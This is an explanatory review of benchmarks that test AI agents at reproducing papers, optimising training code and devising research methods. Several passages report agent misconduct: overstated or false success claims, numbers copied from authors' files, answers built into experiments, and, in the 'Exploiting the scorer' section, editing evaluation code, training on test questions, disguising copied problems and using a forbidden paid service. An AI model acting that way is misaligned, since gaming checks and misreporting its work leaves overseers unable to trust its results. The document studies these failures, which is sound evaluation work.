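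The agent receives the paper, the number it should reproduce and links to the released files, but not the settings of the experiment that produced the number. It also gets a GPU-hour budget based on an estimate of what the experiment needs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audits the run by tracing each reported number back to the program that produced it and recomputing results from saved files where necessary. It scores the run from 0 to 10, and a run counts as a reproduction if it scores at least 8. Partly correct code can raise the audit score without raising the reproduction rate.

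DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall, reproducing 14 of 34 papers in the Run tier (41%), 9 of 33 in the Retrain tier (27%) and 4 of 33 in the Reimplement tier (12%). Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better in the Reimplement tier, with 15%. With so few papers, the difference between 41% and 27% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 41% and 12% is unlikely to be. The tiers contain different papers, so missing code may not account for the whole difference.

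In the Retrain tier, Muse Spark 1.2 reached at least a partial result on 23 of 33 papers and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 22, while the weakest agent, MiniMax-M2.7, did so on 9. The agents differed much less in full reproduction, which ranged from 15% to 27% of papers, and even the stronger ones often failed to recover the published number.

These rates do not describe the strongest AI systems. Three of the four models that Salunkhe and colleagues tested are open-weight (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M2.7 and the small Qwen3.6-27B). They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and gave each agent only one attempt per paper. These choices probably help explain why the best agent failed on most papers with complete releases, even though other models had already saturated CORE-Bench. The agents in RECLAIM also had to choose the experimental settings and work with unfamiliar hardware.

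### Why the attempts failed

The agents rarely ran out of computing time. Failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average. The 12 papers that needed the most computing had a budget of 96 H100-hours each, but the agents used only 6.2% of it and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. A larger budget would not have helped the 68 of 400 runs that never started an experiment, could not build the software or failed before producing a number. Most of the other runs already had time left to look for mistakes.

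The most common agent error was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, such as the untuned model's accuracy in the SharpZO example. This happened in 63 of the 400 runs, 38 of them on papers without released code. In another 46 runs, the agent ran the wrong experiment. Salunkhe and colleagues found that in successful runs where the agent had to rebuild a method, it compared the rebuilt component with a number in the paper before spending much computing time on it.

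In a further 76 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but missed the required result. Nobody tried to reproduce these papers by hand on the same machines, so some of the misses may be due to random seeds, hardware or errors in the papers. Counting them all as the agent's failures may understate its ability.

The agents' own reports were unreliable. They claimed success in 128 runs, while the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions and the auditor confirmed 10, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few, reporting 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. The auditor can also be wrong. Its verdicts on which runs had succeeded agreed at an F1 score of 0.82 with those of people who graded the same runs without seeing its scores.

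The organisers of the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, in which volunteers fully reproduced 12% of the papers, took similar precautions. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers told their AI judge not to trust an agent's assessment of its own work and rechecked every claim that a paper's result was false. People directed the agents, so the 12% is not a success rate for agents working alone.

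### Memorised code and copied numbers

Language models learn from text collected from the internet, and code for almost all the PaperBench papers is online, so an agent may have seen a paper's code before the test. Banning a website during the test does not remove what the model has already learned. Starace and colleagues thought that the models of early 2025 were probably unaffected because the papers were recent, but warned that later models might be affected. Some of the increase in scores since then could come from models remembering the code.

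The same problem affects RECLAIM, which tested four models that were all released after the papers it uses. Models could not have memorised the original code for papers in the Reimplement tier, because their authors never released it. Memory may therefore have raised the 41% and 27% rates more than the 15% rate, which would make the effect of missing code look larger than it is. Falck and colleagues found that every agent they tested did worse on more recent papers. They suggest that this is because training data contains less about these papers, but they also note that newer papers tend to need more computing power, so the trend does not isolate the effect of memory.

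Agents can also copy a paper's results instead of reproducing them. In 9 of the 400 RECLAIM runs, the agent took a number from the authors' files and reported it as its own measurement. The auditor scores such runs zero. In PaperBench, rerunning the script on a fresh machine exposes numbers left over from the agent's session, but a script could still print the published number without computing it. When grading result items, the judge sees the script, its log and its output files but not the rest of the source code, so it might miss this. Starace and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out such loopholes.

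It is harder to notice when an agent builds the answer into the experiment. One of Falck and colleagues' tasks concerns Voyager, an agent that learns skills by exploring and reuses them on new crafting tasks. In its best attempt, Claude supplied a library that already contained the skills needed for those crafting tasks. The figure could look right even though the experiment no longer tested whether Voyager could learn.

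### Training an agent to reproduce figures

Falck and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to reproduce papers better. They built 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. For each task, they removed one results figure from a paper and asked the agent to recreate it by experiment. Their agent, Faraday, is a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numerical weights). It focuses on deciding what to test and whether to trust the outcome, and uses Codex with the much larger GPT-5.5 to write code.

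Faraday trained on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers, making eight attempts at each. An AI judge scored each attempt against a rubric and marked which steps deserved the most credit. The training program then adjusted Faraday's weights to make the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. The rubric covered how closely the figure matched the original, whether it supported the claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, how well Faraday used its computing budget, and whether it cheated. Faraday could not see the rubric.

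After training, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks. Faraday had trained on those tasks, so the better test is the other 68, which come from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry. It beat both models on 60% of those, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

Access to a strong coding agent does not explain the improvement. With the same access, the untrained version of Faraday's model did worse than every other agent in the comparison. Falck and colleagues also automatically rewrote the instructions for GPT-5.5 over 24 rounds, using feedback from the judge, but its score hardly changed.

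In one task, the coding agent had to train a small neural network to produce a regular rhythm, and its first attempts failed. It then started to set the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the right figure without testing whether the network could learn. Faraday stopped the agent and found a training procedure that worked, which may reflect what Faraday learned in its own training. Falck and colleagues picked this example from the tasks where Faraday had the largest advantage, so it does not show how often Faraday behaves this way.

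The study's main weakness is that the same kind of AI judge provided both the training signal and the final scores, so Faraday may have learned partly to do what this judge rewards. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank some of the attempts and compared the rankings using a measure that is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The judge's agreement with the experts was only 0.19, but the experts had no firm consensus to match, since their agreement with one another was 0.30. The two versions of the judge also disagreed strongly on the tasks used in this comparison, so agreement with experts may be better on ordinary tasks.

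In another comparison, experts preferred Faraday's work to that of both rivals in 29 of 41 cases. The judge had already given Faraday a large advantage in all 41, so the result supports the judge's verdict on Faraday's best work but cannot show that people prefer its work on average. Four authors who looked at Faraday's reproductions of their own figures praised parts of them but complained about needlessly convoluted code and test problems that were too easy.

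Faraday's training tasks used far less computing power than most research needs. Falck and colleagues also tested Faraday and Claude on eight larger tasks that needed up to eight hours on eight powerful GPUs, and Faraday did better on five. This is encouraging, but eight tasks are too few to show that the skill carries over to larger experiments.

To test whether Faraday's performance carries over to new experiments, Falck and colleagues had Claude write 20 variations on ten of the papers. Half kept the original claim but used a different dataset or environment, and half kept the setting but tested a different claim. The judge scored Faraday higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20. Falck and colleagues caution that they never checked the judge's scores against people's on tasks of this kind, and there is no published figure to compare the results with. Even if the judge's scores are accurate,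 Faraday was testing claims that Claude had chosen for it.

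## Improving a score when the goal is fixed

In optimisation, the researcher chooses the method but not the goal. Much everyday machine learning is optimisation, such as speeding up a training program or making a model more accurate on a company's data. Kirgis and colleagues found agents beating human experts at AI research in evaluations that also have a fixed metric.

### The optimisation loop

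Most agents that optimise a score repeat the same few steps:

1. Propose a change to the best program so far, such as a different learning rate.
2. Edit the code.
3. Run the program and measure its score.
4. Keep the change if the score beats the best so far. Otherwise, go back to the previous version.
5. Return to step 1, or submit the best version if the budget has run out.

In one run from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours and one GPU to train Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, to write short Python functions. Before this training, the model solved none of the first 20 problems the agent tested it on. The agent found a public set of programming examples, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test problems, and began training on 203,178 of them. After almost six hours, the training timed out 38% of the way through. The agent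 then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file and measured a score of 28.7% on 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, it trained again on up to 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%.

That agent kept one program and improved it one change at a time, which can fail when the effect of one change depends on another. Suppose a higher learning rate lowers the score, and so does a stronger penalty on large weights, but the two together raise it. A loop that tests each change alone and discards every failure will never find the pair.

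Tree search keeps the earlier versions of a program. AIDE, an agent from the company Weco, can return to one of them and edit it differently, so one bad edit doesn't spoil the rest of the search. Evolutionary search, which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses, keeps a population of programs, picks good ones as parents and has a language model write variations on them.

Even these methods may discard useful components. According to *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026), a search that ranks whole programs by score can drop a component before anyone learns how much it helps when combined with others. The Praxist system runs several agents at once and assigns them different kinds of change to test. It records what each experiment showed and how well later tests support that finding, so the next generation can combine findings from different programs.

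In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) compared three styles of search on eight research problems, such as learning new classes without forgetting old ones. Each problem came with working research code and a baseline method to beat, and the agent had 100 steps. No humans competed. The AI Scientist, which tests many ideas in parallel, came first or tied for first on six problems, and AIDE did so on two. Claude Code, which refined one line of work, tied for first on one. Zou and colleagues conclude that searching broadly improves results.

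Their data supports this only weakly, because the agents did very different amounts of work. The AI Scientist completed all its steps, while Claude Code completed 7% of them on average before it stopped. AIDE completed 38% with one model and 79% with another, and it could edit only one file at a time. The comparison may mostly show that an agent does better when it keeps working. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less likely to stop early.

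### Competing on Kaggle

Kaggle is a website where people compete to make the best predictions on a dataset. For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues at OpenAI selected 75 past competitions from 586 candidates. *MLEvolve* (2026) reports estimates that an experienced engineer could solve 22 of them in under two hours and 38 in two to ten hours, and would need longer for the other 15. An agent normally has 24 hours per competition. It wins a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have earned one on the human leaderboard. In a competition with 100 to 249 teams, for example, gold requires a place in the top ten.

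Scores have risen quickly. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 system that reached medal level in up to 47% of the competitions. In August 2026, Li and colleagues reported that Praxist won medals in 60 of the 75 competitions (80%), 49 of them gold. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 won medals in 55 (73.3%), 34 of them gold. Its model fees were $38,370, compared with $3,054 for Praxist. These are the developers' own figures from a single pass through the benchmark, so Praxist's five-medal lead could be partly luck, but the rise from 47% is too large for luck to explain.

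A gold medal on MLE-bench means that the agent would probably have placed near the top of the original Kaggle competition, not that it would beat the same competitors today. They competed years ago with the tools of the time, and the winners often published their solutions, which a model may have read in training. The comparison with humans is also inexact because Kaggle keeps the original test answers private, so MLE-bench splits the data into its own training and test sets.

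Medals are also a coarse measure. In *MLE-World* (2026), a plain version of AIDE won gold with six of its 51 submissions (11.8%), and another agent, Fusion, with three of its 51 (5.9%). But Fusion submitted valid entries more often and placed an average of 10.4 percentile points higher on the leaderboards. Of the 31 golds won by all the agents, 17 came from a single competition.

### Agents and experts with the same amount of time

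In RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues released in 2024, human experts and AI agents work on the same seven research-engineering problems under the same time limits. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

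As on PaperBench, the agents took an early lead, but the experts made better use of additional time. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested in both cases, so the point at which humans catch up has probably moved. Still, a claim that an agent beats experts means little without the time limit.

Newer agents can also run out of useful things to try. When Rank and colleagues varied the time limit in their benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 improved little after five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving for the full ten hours. The researchers also tried 20-hour runs but abandoned them because the agents often stopped before ten hours.

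### Training a language model in ten hours

PostTrainBench is closer to what AI companies do. A base model has learned to continue text but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. The agent gets one of four small base models and one of seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding, medical advice, creative writing and function calling (writing a correct command for a software tool). The agent also gets internet access, ten hours and one H100 GPU. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

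For comparison, Rank and colleagues tested the developers' own post-trained versions of the same four models. These averaged 51.1%, compared with 7.5% for the base models. In the first published results, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 23.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about five months before Opus 4.6, scored 9.9%. In the version of *PostTrainBench* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, the best agent scored 27.9%.

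The latest scores are in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which lists an official 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and reports 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from its own tests. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the paper's tests used a less powerful GPU but gave the agents extra instructions and datasets downloaded in advance.

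Much of the early gain came from fixing how the models format their answers. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the base models scored 8.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, often because they put their answers in the wrong format. Showing the models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their overall average from 7.5% to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Going much higher probably requires harder techniques, such as learning from a stronger model.

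Claude Opus 4.6's scores support this. Judging by the benchmark's weighting, about a third of its gain over the base models came from function calling, which depends heavily on exact syntax. Another quarter came from GPQA, although the trained models averaged only 25.5% there, about the same as guessing.

Agents did beat the developers on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, whereas Google's own version scores 67%. Google was building a general assistant that had to chat, reason and write in many languages, while the agent could give up those abilities to do well on one test. Ten hours of specialised training can therefore beat broad training on a single measure.

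### Known recipes, combinations and new methods

Rank and colleagues read the agents' training programs to see how the agents raised their scores. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. Only the Claude agents added reinforcement learning, and they used a published method called GRPO in an order familiar from an earlier published model. The agents spent most of their effort choosing data and adjusting settings.

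Gao and colleagues report that early gains usually came from training all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, and from correctly setting the token that marks the end of an answer. Without that token, a model may give the right answer and then keep writing. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, one agent then switched to two better-suited public datasets, filtered them and continued training at a lower learning rate. These are all known recipes with adjusted settings, and the whole sequence is at most a combination of them.

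An agent can also learn such a recipe from examples. Gao and colleagues collected 324 successful sessions from stronger models and trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on them. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8% in the same tests. Before this training, the Qwen model often failed to write a training program that ran. Gao and colleagues have not used the improved agent to train its successor.

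Judgement about what to try still made a difference. GPT-5.4 made 586 training attempts across the 28 tasks, and 19% of them improved on the best score so far. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made only 202, but 49% of them improved on the best score, and its final score was ten points higher. GPT-5.4 tended to run small experiments with a few hundred examples each, while DeepSeek sometimes had the small model learn from a larger one, a simple strategy that the rules allow.

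Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, got a similar result from autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and keeps the changes that help. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that he had tuned his GPT-2 training setup by hand for months before letting an agent work on it for one night. The agent found fine adjustments that he had missed despite his long experience, some of which affected one another. The result was again a known recipe with better settings. Karpathy concludes that researchers should take themselves out of the loop where an objective metric exists, but he does not expect the same progress on work that is harder to measure.

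The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. In a 2025 test by Zhao and colleagues, the best agents recovered only 46% of the speedup that people had achieved, even with hints. In 2026, the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten its human baseline in a large automated search over training configurations. The two tests differ, but they suggest rapid progress at tuning a well-studied program.

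In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a new procedure for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. It uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. Anyone can check the procedure with algebra, so the result cannot be due to a lucky random seed. Optimisation does not usually produce such discoveries. Rank and colleagues cite AlgoTune, in which language models made numerical programs moderately faster without inventing any new algorithms. The human entries in *TasteVal* also consisted almost entirely of known parts.

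Anthropic has its models speed up a program that trains a small language model. It reports that the speedup grew from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The task stayed the same, so the increase is informative, but the figure of 52 is harder to interpret because it depends on how slow the original program was. Engineers have already optimised the code for large models, so a similar speedup there is unlikely, and the figure alone is not enough to estimate how much AI progress would accelerate.

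Wen and colleagues (2026) had agents work in parallel on the safety problem of training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Kirgis and colleagues describe the result as an improvement over a bounded human comparison, so it is not evidence that the agents would beat people with unlimited time. The task was also easier to score than most safety research, because the strong model's performance directly showed whether a method worked.

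### Exploiting the scorer

An agent that can try anything may find ways to raise the score without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. In early versions of PostTrainBench, one agent edited the evaluation program to inflate its score, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training the one it was given. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and had a language model inspect every run. They gave any run that broke the rules the base model's score.

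The agents still broke the rules. In a later batch of runs, the inspector raised 23 flags across five agents for training on test material. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 copied coding problems from the test and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model and said so in its notes.

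Some violations look more like mistakes. The function-calling benchmark has a file labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it. The same agent acknowledged early in one session that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data. Hours later, after repeated failures, it used it. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could still see.

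Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits, but their data only partly supports this. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no flags, while MiniMax M2.5 cheated but scored barely above the base models. The agents also had different numbers of runs, so some had more chances to break the rules.

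Diagnosing a model's failures can be hard to distinguish from cheating. Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed, then wrote training examples for those exact failures. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, but Gao and colleagues teach agents to study failed cases, as a good engineer would. In practice, the difference is whether the new training data also helps with questions the agent has never seen.

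### Overfitting and lucky runs

A score can also mislead when nobody has cheated. Researchers usually choose between versions of a model by comparing their scores on a validation set, which contains examples not used for training. If an agent compares hundreds of versions on the same examples, it will gradually select features that happen to suit those examples. The validation score then rises faster than performance on new data, which is a form of overfitting.

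In the Gemma example, the agent measured its progress on 150 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, so it chose between versions using largely the same problems that determined its final score. Three attempts leave little room for overfitting, but hundreds would leave much more. Gao and colleagues found a related problem when agents test on a small subset to save time. This works at first, but once the subset score stops rising, further tuning may improve results only on those questions. The more successful agents often returned to the full set in the later stages.

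Random variation between runs adds to the problem. Suppose that a program scores 75% on average, an agent tries many changes to it, and none of them has any effect. Scores still vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, as in the invented SharpZO runs. The agent reports the highest score it has seen:

| Equally good variants tried | Average best score | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
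| 1 | 75.0% | None |
| 10 | 76.2% | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 76.9% | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 77.4% | 2.4 points |

The more variants the agent tries, the better the highest-scoring one looks, though all of them are equally good. The log would look like steady progress. If the first score belongs to the original program, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. Over 100 variants, these chances add up to about 4.2, so an agent that keeps every variant that sets a new high score would log about four successive improvements that aren't real.

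In practice, some changes do help. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the random variation between runs is the same as before. The best of 100 would then appear to be about 2.3 points above average, but if the agent ran the same program again, it would on average score only about 0.7 points above. Selecting the highest score still finds a better program than picking at random, but that score greatly exaggerates the gain.

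Some published benchmark scores have this bias. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that its agent won medals in 54 of the 75 MLE-bench competitions, counting the best of three runs in each, and notes that this is not the same as the average rate per run. The difference can be large. An agent with an independent 50% chance of a medal on each run would, on average, win medals in 87.5% of competitions if the best of three runs counted.

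Zou and colleagues also ran each agent three times and used the best result on the test data. One task is to estimate the average effect of a treatment, scored by the distance between the estimate and the true value. AIDE reduced this error from 0.2057 to 0.0000. If an agent produces hundreds of different estimates, one will probably be very close to the true value even if the agent's method is no better than the baseline, so such a score needs confirmation on new data.

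Rerunning the best few candidates with new seeds removes most of the luck due to the seed, but not the luck due to the validation questions, because a model that happens to suit those questions will suit them again on the next run. To remove that luck too, the researcher needs fresh questions that played no part in the search. The researcher can use them to choose between candidates only once, because after that they become another validation set.

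## What happens when the method is withheld

PaperBench supplies the method and MLE-bench leaves it to the agent, but comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of withholding the method, because the tasks and scoring also differ. Comparing RECLAIM's tiers has a similar problem, since each tier contains different papers. A cleaner experiment gives an agent the same project several times, with the same scoring, and varies only the amount of guidance.

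### Four versions of one project

Zhou and colleagues built ASI-Bench this way. It has 60 research projects from 11 fields, including physics, biology, medicine and computer science, and each project comes with four prompts. They tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold, all but one three times.

In the worked example, the agent receives snapshots of a pattern that spreads over a two-dimensional surface and changes with time, along with a file of parameters and a starting state. The agent has to build a model that reproduces the snapshots, predict the pattern at a later time and measure some of its physical properties.

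The fullest prompt, B1, gives the equation that governs the pattern and a method for solving it. The agent is to break the pattern into waves of different lengths and move each wave forward in time with a scheme called ETDRK4, whose formulas are in the prompt. The scheme matters because the equation is stiff, meaning some waves change so much faster than others that a simple solver needs tiny time steps or fails.

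B2 leaves out the equation and the formulas. It describes effects such as weak damping and the growth of long waves, and recommends a wave-based solver that can handle stiffness, such as ETDRK4. B3 gives only the data, the goal and the required outputs. B4 adds distractions to B3, including descriptions of unrelated equations, bad suggestions, and chatter about sport and the semiconductor market.

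| Version | Guidance on the method | Average score of the 18 combinations | Score of GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Full procedure | 50.91 | 71.78 |
| B2 | Type of method | 29.10 | 49.57 |
| B3 | None | 26.62 | 51.60 |
| B4 | None, with distractions | 26.99 | 50.41 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that ran in the Codex scaffold at its highest reasoning setting, had the best overall score.

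### Choosing a method and making it work

Agents lost an average of 21.8 points when they no longer had the procedure (B1 to B2), and only 2.5 more when they also had to choose the method (B2 to B3). All 18 combinations lost about 13 points or more in the first step. In the second, 15 lost points and three gained slightly. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0 points, but its B3 score had a standard deviation of 3.65 points between runs, so the gain is probably due to chance.

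Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a method into a complete research procedure. In the example, using a wave-based solver is a single choice, but making it work also requires choosing a time step, handling the stiff terms, preventing numerical errors from contaminating the short waves, and checking the output against the snapshots.

Some capable models lost more than the average between B2 and B3. Kimi K3 lost 7.5 points in the Claude Code scaffold, GPT-5.5 lost 6.0, and Claude Opus 5 lost 5.1 in its only run. An agent that rarely gets a method working has few points to lose by choosing a bad one, so the choice could matter more as agents get better at making methods work. Even in proportional terms, though, removing the procedure had a much larger effect than removing the method. Removing the procedure lowered the average score by 43%, and removing the method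 then lowered the remaining score by 9%.

Agents also processed more tokens (word fragments) per project in B2, where they knew the type of method, than in B3, where they had to choose it (6.91 million compared with about 5.4 million). In B1, they processed 4.35 million. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a named method commits agents to one direction but leaves them to reconstruct the details. In B3, an agent can pick a method it already knows how to implement. Moving from B2 to B3 therefore removes a constraint as well as some help, so the small net loss may understate how useful the help was.

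### Other explanations for the drop

In the dynamical-system example, going from B1 to B2 removes the governing equation as well as the procedure, so the agent has to work out which equation fits the data. That is part of the scientific problem, and perfect knowledge of solvers would not settle it. If other projects are built the same way, some of the 21.8-point loss comes from having to find the right model of the system.

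Another part may come from having to guess the choices behind the reference result. Each project's contributor also writes the script that generates that result. The full procedure probably resembles the script, so an agent that follows the procedure will tend to make the same choices. An agent without it may make a different but reasonable choice, get a different number and lose points. Five rounds of human review should have caught the worst of these cases, but probably not every case.

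Having to choose a method hurts performance only slightly, which is less surprising given that every project has a known solution. The B3 prompt in the example mentions that the surface is periodic, so a pattern leaving one edge re-enters at the opposite one. To anyone trained in the field, this suggests a wave-based solver. A strong model was presumably trained on many textbooks that make the same connection, so B3 may test recall of the standard method more than the ability to devise one.

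How much an agent loses without guidance also seems to depend on what it already knows. *MatToolBench* (2026) tests agents on materials-science software with and without hints about how to use it. On database queries with a standardised syntax, GPT-5.4 fell from 85% to 75% without the hints, and another model stayed at 70%. On tasks in the plotting program Origin, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 53% to 16%. *MatToolBench* suggests, as an explanation for the database result, that the models had seen enough of the standard syntax in training.

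The agents in ASI-Bench had no external tools, so they presumably could not look up a forgotten formula the way a human researcher would. Zhou and colleagues report no human scores, so it is unclear whether an expert would lose as many points. The results also provide little evidence about machine learning, which is not one of the benchmark's 11 fields, although some computer science or robotics projects may involve it. Apex Intelligence, a start-up that publishes the benchmark's code, says it builds "self-evolving AI systems", so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such systems.

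### Errors that multiply

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, ran a similar experiment on machine-learning papers, but withheld code instead of instructions. Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, removes one to five functions, averaging 26 lines each, from the working code of four papers. The agent reads the paper, with its numerical results removed, then rewrites the functions and runs the experiments. It passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code gives.

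With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks. With two missing it passed 9.6%, and with five missing most models scored close to zero. Simple multiplication explains most of this drop, which Kim and colleagues call precipitous. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of getting each function right, independently of the others, it will get two right 13.3% of the time and five right 0.6% of the time. Kim and colleagues tested 94 tasks with two missing functions, too few to distinguish 9.6% from 13.3% with any confidence.

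The same arithmetic may explain part of the ASI-Bench result. A full procedure specifies dozens of small decisions, and an agent without it can go wrong at any of them. Choosing the method is only one more decision, though an important one.

Debugging helped the agents in AutoExperiment. Their first attempt crashed in 69% of runs, but in 29% of runs they repaired the code enough to run it. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the tasks with one missing function when it could choose its next step after seeing an error, compared with 8.3% when it had to follow a fixed sequence. Without the paper, it still passed 34.1%, partly because it could infer some functions from the surrounding code. With four functions missing and no paper, it passed none of the tasks.

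*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the research process, with 461 tasks made from 51 machine-learning papers. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed, which puts it in roughly the position of B2. It has 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion.

The best agent overall, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, met 18.4% of the design criteria and 20.3% of the implementation criteria, and scored 21.0% on its conclusions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met more of the implementation criteria (35.0%). The o3-mini agent got everything correct, with running code, in only 0.5% of experiments, and no other model did better.

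The 0.5% figure partly reflects how strict the test is. Each task has about 28 graded items on average, so even an agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each item right would complete only about 5% of the tasks. The scores on the separate parts better show how weak these agents were. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, repeats the same headline figures, so they describe models that are now well out of date.

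The failures broadly match those in ASI-Bench. The most common was code that lacked an essential component, with a prevalence of 39.7%, compared with 16.1% for incomplete or misclassified variables in the design. Some agents wrote plausible answers without running the experiment. However, the AI judge compares each design with the original paper's and counts irrelevant additions as errors, so a researcher who designed a different but equally sound experiment could lose points too.

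### Devising a method that beats the baselines

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses five papers that major conferences singled out in 2025. For each, it keeps the data, the baselines and the scoring program but removes the paper's own method. It rewards any method that scores higher than the baselines, whether or not it resembles the original. An agent running GPT-5 had 12 hours, one GPU and $10 of model fees to devise such a method, and made three attempts at each task.

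The agent beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 attempts. On average, it completed 26.5% of each task's sub-tasks, such as testing the method on other datasets. It usually scored below baselines whose working code it already had.

In the successful attempt, the agent had to identify which moments in a time series, such as sensor readings, led a model to its classification. A known technique, Integrated Gradients, traces the score of the predicted class back to the inputs. The agent instead traced the margin by which the predicted class was ahead, averaged the result over noisy copies of the data and smoothed it over time.

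The agent's method scored 0.589 on one of the task's two measures, well above the original paper's 0.463 and the best baseline's 0.448. On the other measure it scored 0.525, below both the original (0.602) and the baseline (0.573). Compared with the original, it scored 27% higher on the first measure and 13% lower on the second, an average of 7% higher. The claim that the agent surpassed the human solution therefore depends on combining the two measures or choosing the favourable one.

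Garikaparthi and colleagues call the method novel and complementary to the original. It combines a known technique, a published way of averaging over noise, and a different choice of what to explain, so it would count as invention as defined here if the improvement holds up. But the agent could run the scoring program while it worked, so some of the gain may be overfitting.

Agents seldom explored very different ideas, even though nobody told them which method to use. In a task about learning new classes without forgetting old ones, the agents made more than 20 attempts, and in all of them they trained a small set of added weights and penalised changes to important ones. In a task on processing materials-science text, the agents always wrote pattern-matching rules, whereas the original researchers had collected thousands of documents and trained a model on them. Garikaparthi and colleagues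 suggest that the baseline code often influenced the agents' first idea, which the agents then kept adjusting.

### Giving the idea back

A bad result in ResearchGym could mean that the agent had a bad idea or that it failed to make a good one work. To tell which, Garikaparthi and colleagues ran each task again and gave the agent a short description of the original method's central idea, but no code or settings. The table shows scores on the main sub-task as a percentage of the original paper's score, averaged where there are two measures.

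| Task | Best baseline | Average of three attempts | Best of three | One attempt with the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without forgetting | 99% | 40% | 94% | 89% |
| Materials-science text | 99% | 17% | 49% | 83% |
| Matching images and text | 98% | 63% | 96% | 93% |
| Explaining time series | 96% | 64% | 107% | No valid result |
| Reinforcement learning | 83% | 14% | 34% | 2% |

Knowing the idea helped most with the materials-science text, but no attempt given the idea beat the baseline. In the reinforcement-learning task, the agent had to train a generator of artificial experience. Its plan described the idea accurately, but the generator never produced any data. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution holds agents back more than ideas do. Because each task had a single attempt and results varied widely between attempts, the experiment can't establish how much knowing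 the idea helps, but it shows that having a proven idea was not enough.

This agrees with ASI-Bench, where agents lost little when they had to choose the method themselves. In a similar test, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gave agents insights that agents had written down from earlier tasks. The insights changed the agents' first solutions and how they searched, but did not consistently improve the final results.

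Some execution failures had little to do with machine learning. In one ResearchGym run, Claude Code noticed that a training log had stopped changing at 12:57 but decided that the output might be delayed. At 22:13 it was still waiting for the program, which had crashed. More time did not help much. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best GPT-5 attempts another 12 hours and $10, most stopped improving, and the agent spent the extra time on retries.

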